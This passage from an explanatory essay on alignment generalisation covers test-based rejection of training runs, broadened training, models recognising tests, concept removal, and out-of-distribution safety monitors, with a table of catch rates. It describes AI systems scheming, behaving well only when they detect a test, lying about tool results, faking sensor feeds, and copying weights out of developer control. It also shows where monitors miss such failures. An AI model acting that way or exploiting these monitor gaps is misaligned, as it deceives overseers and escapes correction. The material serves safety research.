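Rejecting runs can also make a test less reliable if developers keep adjusting their methods in response to its results. MacDermott accepts this but says it is much less of a problem in practice. A more worried researcher points out that after each adjustment, developers mostly won't know whether they have improved the AI or just trained away the signal that something was wrong.

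Rejecting runs is also expensive. In MacDermott's example, 18% of runs pass, so the company would need between five and six runs on average to get one that passes. A reply to him, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, uses a hypothetical cost of $10 billion per run, which would bring the total to about $56 billion.

The reply also argues that training on the test is sometimes the better choice. By Bayes' rule,

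odds of alignment after a pass = odds before × P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned)

Training on the test tends to lower the last factor, but it may raise the odds that an AI is aligned before it takes the test. If training raised the share of aligned AIs from 10% to 60%, then even if every AI passed, 60% of those passing would be aligned, compared with MacDermott's 50%. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* suggests that such a gain is most plausible early in training, when an AI's values may still be easy to change and it can't yet fake the answers.

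A footnote to the reply points out a problem with rejection itself, that successive runs aren't independent. The same people think up the ideas, so if one fails, the others are probably worse than they seemed. Suppose there is a 50% chance that half of the company's ideas work and a 50% chance that none do. With MacDermott's test, an AI that passes at the first attempt has a 75% chance of being aligned. If five AIs fail first and the sixth passes, its chance is only about 19%, because the failures suggest that none of the ideas work and that the sixth AI passed by luck.

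Good results on a measure very different from training can also narrow down an AI's possible motives. In another exchange, one alignment researcher argued that few motives could explain why an AI trained on short tasks also does well in years of real-world evaluation. Following instructions is one. Wanting high marks is another, but only if the AI extends "high marks" to evaluations it never trained on. The other researcher replied that even long evaluations can't single out the good motive, because both bad kinds of generalisation he had in mind would also look good over long periods.

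### Adding unusual situations to training

The company could also train on more of the situations it fears, instead of trying to predict how joke training carries over. Seth Herd recommends this in *Broadening the training set for alignment* (2026), drawing on his work with networks that learned to recognise everyday objects. For a network trained on forks with three and five tines, a fork with four is new but close to familiar examples on either side. A wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a glass table, is much further from those examples. Herd thinks that hoping an AI trained as a chatbot will generalise to running the world is a similarly large leap.

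Herd suggests adding new kinds of decision, and new contexts for them, to training. In one of his scenarios, a user argues convincingly that the AI must copy its weights out of its developer's control to prevent a disaster. In another, the AI realises that it could influence the people around it to run the world in ways that nearly everyone would prefer. Developers would generate many versions of each scenario, with different details and lengths. Herd cites CAD2RL, a 2016 project on indoor flight in which varying the walls, lighting and furniture of a simulation greatly improved performance in the real world.

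Here the developers observe the AI in invented situations and rely on it to use the same concepts in real ones. If an AI has learned to defer to certain people in a thousand invented emergencies, it may recognise a real emergency as the same kind of situation. CoinRun gives this some support, since moving the coin in a few levels was enough to change what the agents pursued. But the experimenters knew they had to separate the coin from the end of the level. To separate plain approval from Turner's criterion, someone would have to think of including cheese-making with next year's date.

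One reader of Herd's post doubted that anyone knows which dimensions to broaden in a language model, and worried that the examples would be spread too thinly. If situations differ in just 30 yes-or-no respects, there are over a billion combinations, and a million scenarios cover at most 0.1% of them. Herd replied that nobody has a good description of these dimensions. He added that a model might learn separate concepts for honesty in general and honesty when someone can check, and that training for honesty could mainly strengthen the second.

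Another reader asked where the good answers would come from. If developers have a process that reliably finds the right action in strange situations, they could use it directly. But if the process only repeats obvious lessons from human writing, training on its output seems less exciting. Herd answered that training is more efficient than running such a process every time, and that a capable model might ignore instructions in a prompt more easily than values in its weights.

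Herd also worries that the added lessons may conflict with the rest of training. For example, developers might train a system to seek power ruthlessly and to reason extremely well, then finish by training it to conclude that it is a helpful assistant who would never seek power. He expects a strong reasoner to decide that it had been mistaken about its goals.

### When the model recognises the test

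Another reader raised a more damaging objection, saying that Anthropic had already done much the same thing with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and that this had made the model more aware of being tested. Herd agreed that the attempt seemed to have backfired, and called this really bad news for alignment in general. He suspected the examples had been too few and too alike, and thought more varied contexts should help, but wasn't sure how much.

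A test can't show how an assistant behaves in a new situation if the assistant recognises it as a test, because being scored is familiar from training. The simulated dairy is meant to show what the assistant would do in a place it has never been. If the assistant can tell that the dairy is simulated, it may behave as it did in earlier tests, whatever it would do in a real one.

Suppose the assistant would misuse 10% of real dairies but behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. If it never recognises one, it has about a 1 in 38,000 chance of getting through 100 simulated dairies without a fault. If it recognises 95 of them, only the other five can reveal the misuse, and its chance rises to 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

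Readers of Herd's post informally described how well models could recognise tests in early 2026. One said Claude 3.7 Sonnet was extremely good at this, apparently with few false alarms, and reported that Anthropic had tried and failed to make Claude Opus 4.5 less aware of tests. The same reader thought other recent models were also quite good but more often mistook real use for a test. Herd believed Google's Gemini 3 was "downright paranoid" in this respect.

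False alarms of this kind could be useful. A model that mistakes every strange and important decision for a test would behave well in exactly the situations that developers can't check, like the fitness-seeker that always acts as though it is in training. Herd doesn't want to rely on this happening often enough.

Developers can make their tests harder to recognise by building them from real conversations. This works best for common situations, because a company that has never had a customer with a dairy, for example, has no dairy conversations to copy.

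### Changing what carries over

Some methods keep the training examples as they are and try to change what the network learns from them. Casademunt and colleagues proposed one in 2025 that removes a concept while the model trains. Suppose researchers have found a direction v in a layer's numbers that corresponds to an unwanted concept, such as flattery. With v scaled to length 1, they replace the layer's output x during fine-tuning with

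x − (x · v) v

This deletes the part of x that lies along v. The model can't use flattery to fit the examples, so the updates have to strengthen something else.

The method needs no examples from the new situation, but researchers have to guess which concept would cause harm there and find the direction that represents it. Flattery is an obvious concept to check in an assistant that aims for high ratings, but researchers would not think to check for cheese in a model that tells jokes.

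Inoculation prompting instead links the unwanted behaviour to an instruction that requests it. If the model copies the answer to a faulty test because the prompt asked it to, training is less likely to teach it to copy answers unasked. However, prompts that resemble the instruction may still trigger the behaviour, just as particular prompts still triggered the Hitler answers.

Byrnes has since examined a more drastic remedy in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*. He imagines a future AI with two learning processes, one that builds its picture of the world and one that adjusts its desires to match its rewards. The longer the second process runs, the better the desires fit the reward function, including the function's mistakes. Developers might therefore stop or limit the second process while the first continues.

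He thinks human compassion works partly like this, with the brain updating its sense of other people's feelings when they are physically present and pausing those updates when they are absent. We can then feel for someone far away without gradually learning that distant suffering doesn't affect us. An AI whose reward depends only on visible behaviour lacks this protection, and each time it breaks a rule without getting caught, it learns that doing so is rewarded.

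Byrnes admits that limiting the updates has drawbacks too. The AI's final desires depend heavily on which experiences came before the pause, and afterwards it has to extend them to new cases without correction. If the joke company froze its assistant's wish to amuse people before the assistant learned to flatter raters, the assistant would still have to work out how that wish applies at a dairy. Byrnes describes the choice as "pick your poison" and offers no solution.

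### Caution in unfamiliar situations

An assistant that doesn't know what people want in an unfamiliar situation could stop and ask. Suppose a robot learned to make coffee on a counter that held only mugs and ingredients, and it now finds a vase there. Its training doesn't establish whether breaking the vase would be good, bad or neutral. The robot can find out by asking its owner, but not by thinking more about its training.

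Researchers have proved that, under certain assumptions, a learning agent can avoid catastrophe by asking a mentor for help. Over time, its performance approaches the mentor's and the rate at which it asks falls towards zero. This is encouraging because most guarantees of this kind assume that the agent can recover from any mistake. In the earlier example of a thousand kinds of rare situation, an assistant that asked for help only in the kinds missing from its training would interrupt fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

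The agent has to notice that it needs help, though, and this proved difficult in CoinRun. Sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar situations did worse than simply having the agent ask for help if it had spent a while on a level without solving it. A detector probably misses a level with the coin in a new place because the level contains nothing the agent hasn't seen. The mentor that supplied the help had trained on the new levels, so the developers needed to have those levels already.

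Researchers added a line to language models' prompts saying that the agent could quit, and should do so if it couldn't rule out harmful consequences. On a scale from 0 to 3, this raised safety by 0.4 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. The change is worth making, but an assistant's caution may not carry over to an unfamiliar setting such as a dairy, and a scheming model would have good reason not to ask for help.

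### Monitoring the system in use

After release, developers can watch for situations they could not foresee. A monitor reads the assistant's conversations, including those at the real dairy, and flags any that look unsafe. But most monitors are themselves trained networks, so they may fail on unfamiliar cases, like the assistant.

In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) measured how badly monitors perform on kinds of failure missing from their training data. Companies have already trained their own monitors on most known kinds of failure, so the researchers trained new ones on a restricted set of safe and unsafe conversations, then tested them on seven kinds of failure that the set left out. In one, an assistant tells the user that a tool worked when it didn't. Tools had always worked in the training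 conversations, and the monitor seems to have learned that conversations with tools are safe.

They combined this sort of monitor, called a guard model, with detectors that measure how unusual a conversation is. One detector used *perplexity*, which is high when a language model finds the text hard to predict. Another took the numbers x that the guard model's last layer produced for a conversation and calculated the Mahalanobis distance from the safe training conversations, whose average is μ and whose spread is described by the matrix Σ:

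distance² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

A departure counts more in directions where safe conversations vary little. The researchers added the unusualness score to the guard model's score and set the threshold so that 1% of familiar safe conversations would trigger a false alarm. The table gives the share of unsafe conversations that the monitors caught when built on Google's Gemma 2 9B.

| Kind of failure | Guard model alone | With both detectors |
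|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Jailbreaks (prompts that get round safety training) | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |

Feng and colleagues report averages of 38.8% and 45.7%, but these include the familiar conversations in the first row. For the seven unfamiliar failures alone, the averages are about 31% and 39%. None of the methods they tried caught even 20% of the insecure code or of either kind of deception about tools. Still, with another family of models, a small guard model plus detectors did at least as well as a guard model 20 times its size.

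The detectors flag unusual conversations whether or not they are harmful, and many are harmless. When the researchers translated safe conversations into Swahili, the guard model alone flagged none of them, while the version with the distance detector flagged 98.4%. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the detector's training data cut this to 7.6%. So developers can quickly remove false alarms once they have checked that the flagged conversations are safe. But harmful Swahili conversations would presumably also look less unusual to the detector after this training, leaving the guard model to catch them.

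Even a 1% false alarm rate produces many false alarms for a popular product. If the joke company's assistant has 100 million conversations, the monitor will flag about a million safe ones. If all of the roughly 100 dairy conversations go wrong and the monitor catches 39 of them, a reviewer would have to read about 25,000 flagged conversations on average to find each bad one.

The researchers also tested whether more varied training would make detectors unnecessary. They trained seven guard models, each on the original data plus a different kind of failure. For each kind, they counted the conversations caught by at least one of the models not trained on it, then trained a single guard model on all the kinds except that one. If variety itself helps, the single model should catch more than the separate models combined. It did much better on scheming and hidden tool use, but for most kinds there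 was little difference. This is also a reason for caution about Herd's proposal, although a monitor that judges conversations may not learn in the same way as an assistant that takes part in them.

The Alignment Research Center has looked for a way to catch failures that nobody has seen before and that leave no visible trace. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* considers an AI that predicts what a set of sensors will show. In training, it predicts coherent readings because the sensors reflect a coherent world. If someone tampers with the sensors, the readings will still be coherent, but only because the tamperer made them so. Developers who could detect this change of mechanism could raise the alarm even though every reading looked fine. At the dairy, they could tell whether a camera feed shows clean vats because the vats are clean or because the assistant has faked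 the feed.

This would require efficient ways of telling mechanisms apart inside a network. It also treats whatever mechanism was at work in training as normal. If the assistant was already scheming during training, it told its jokes to serve its long-term goal, and the same reasoning at the dairy might not look unusual.
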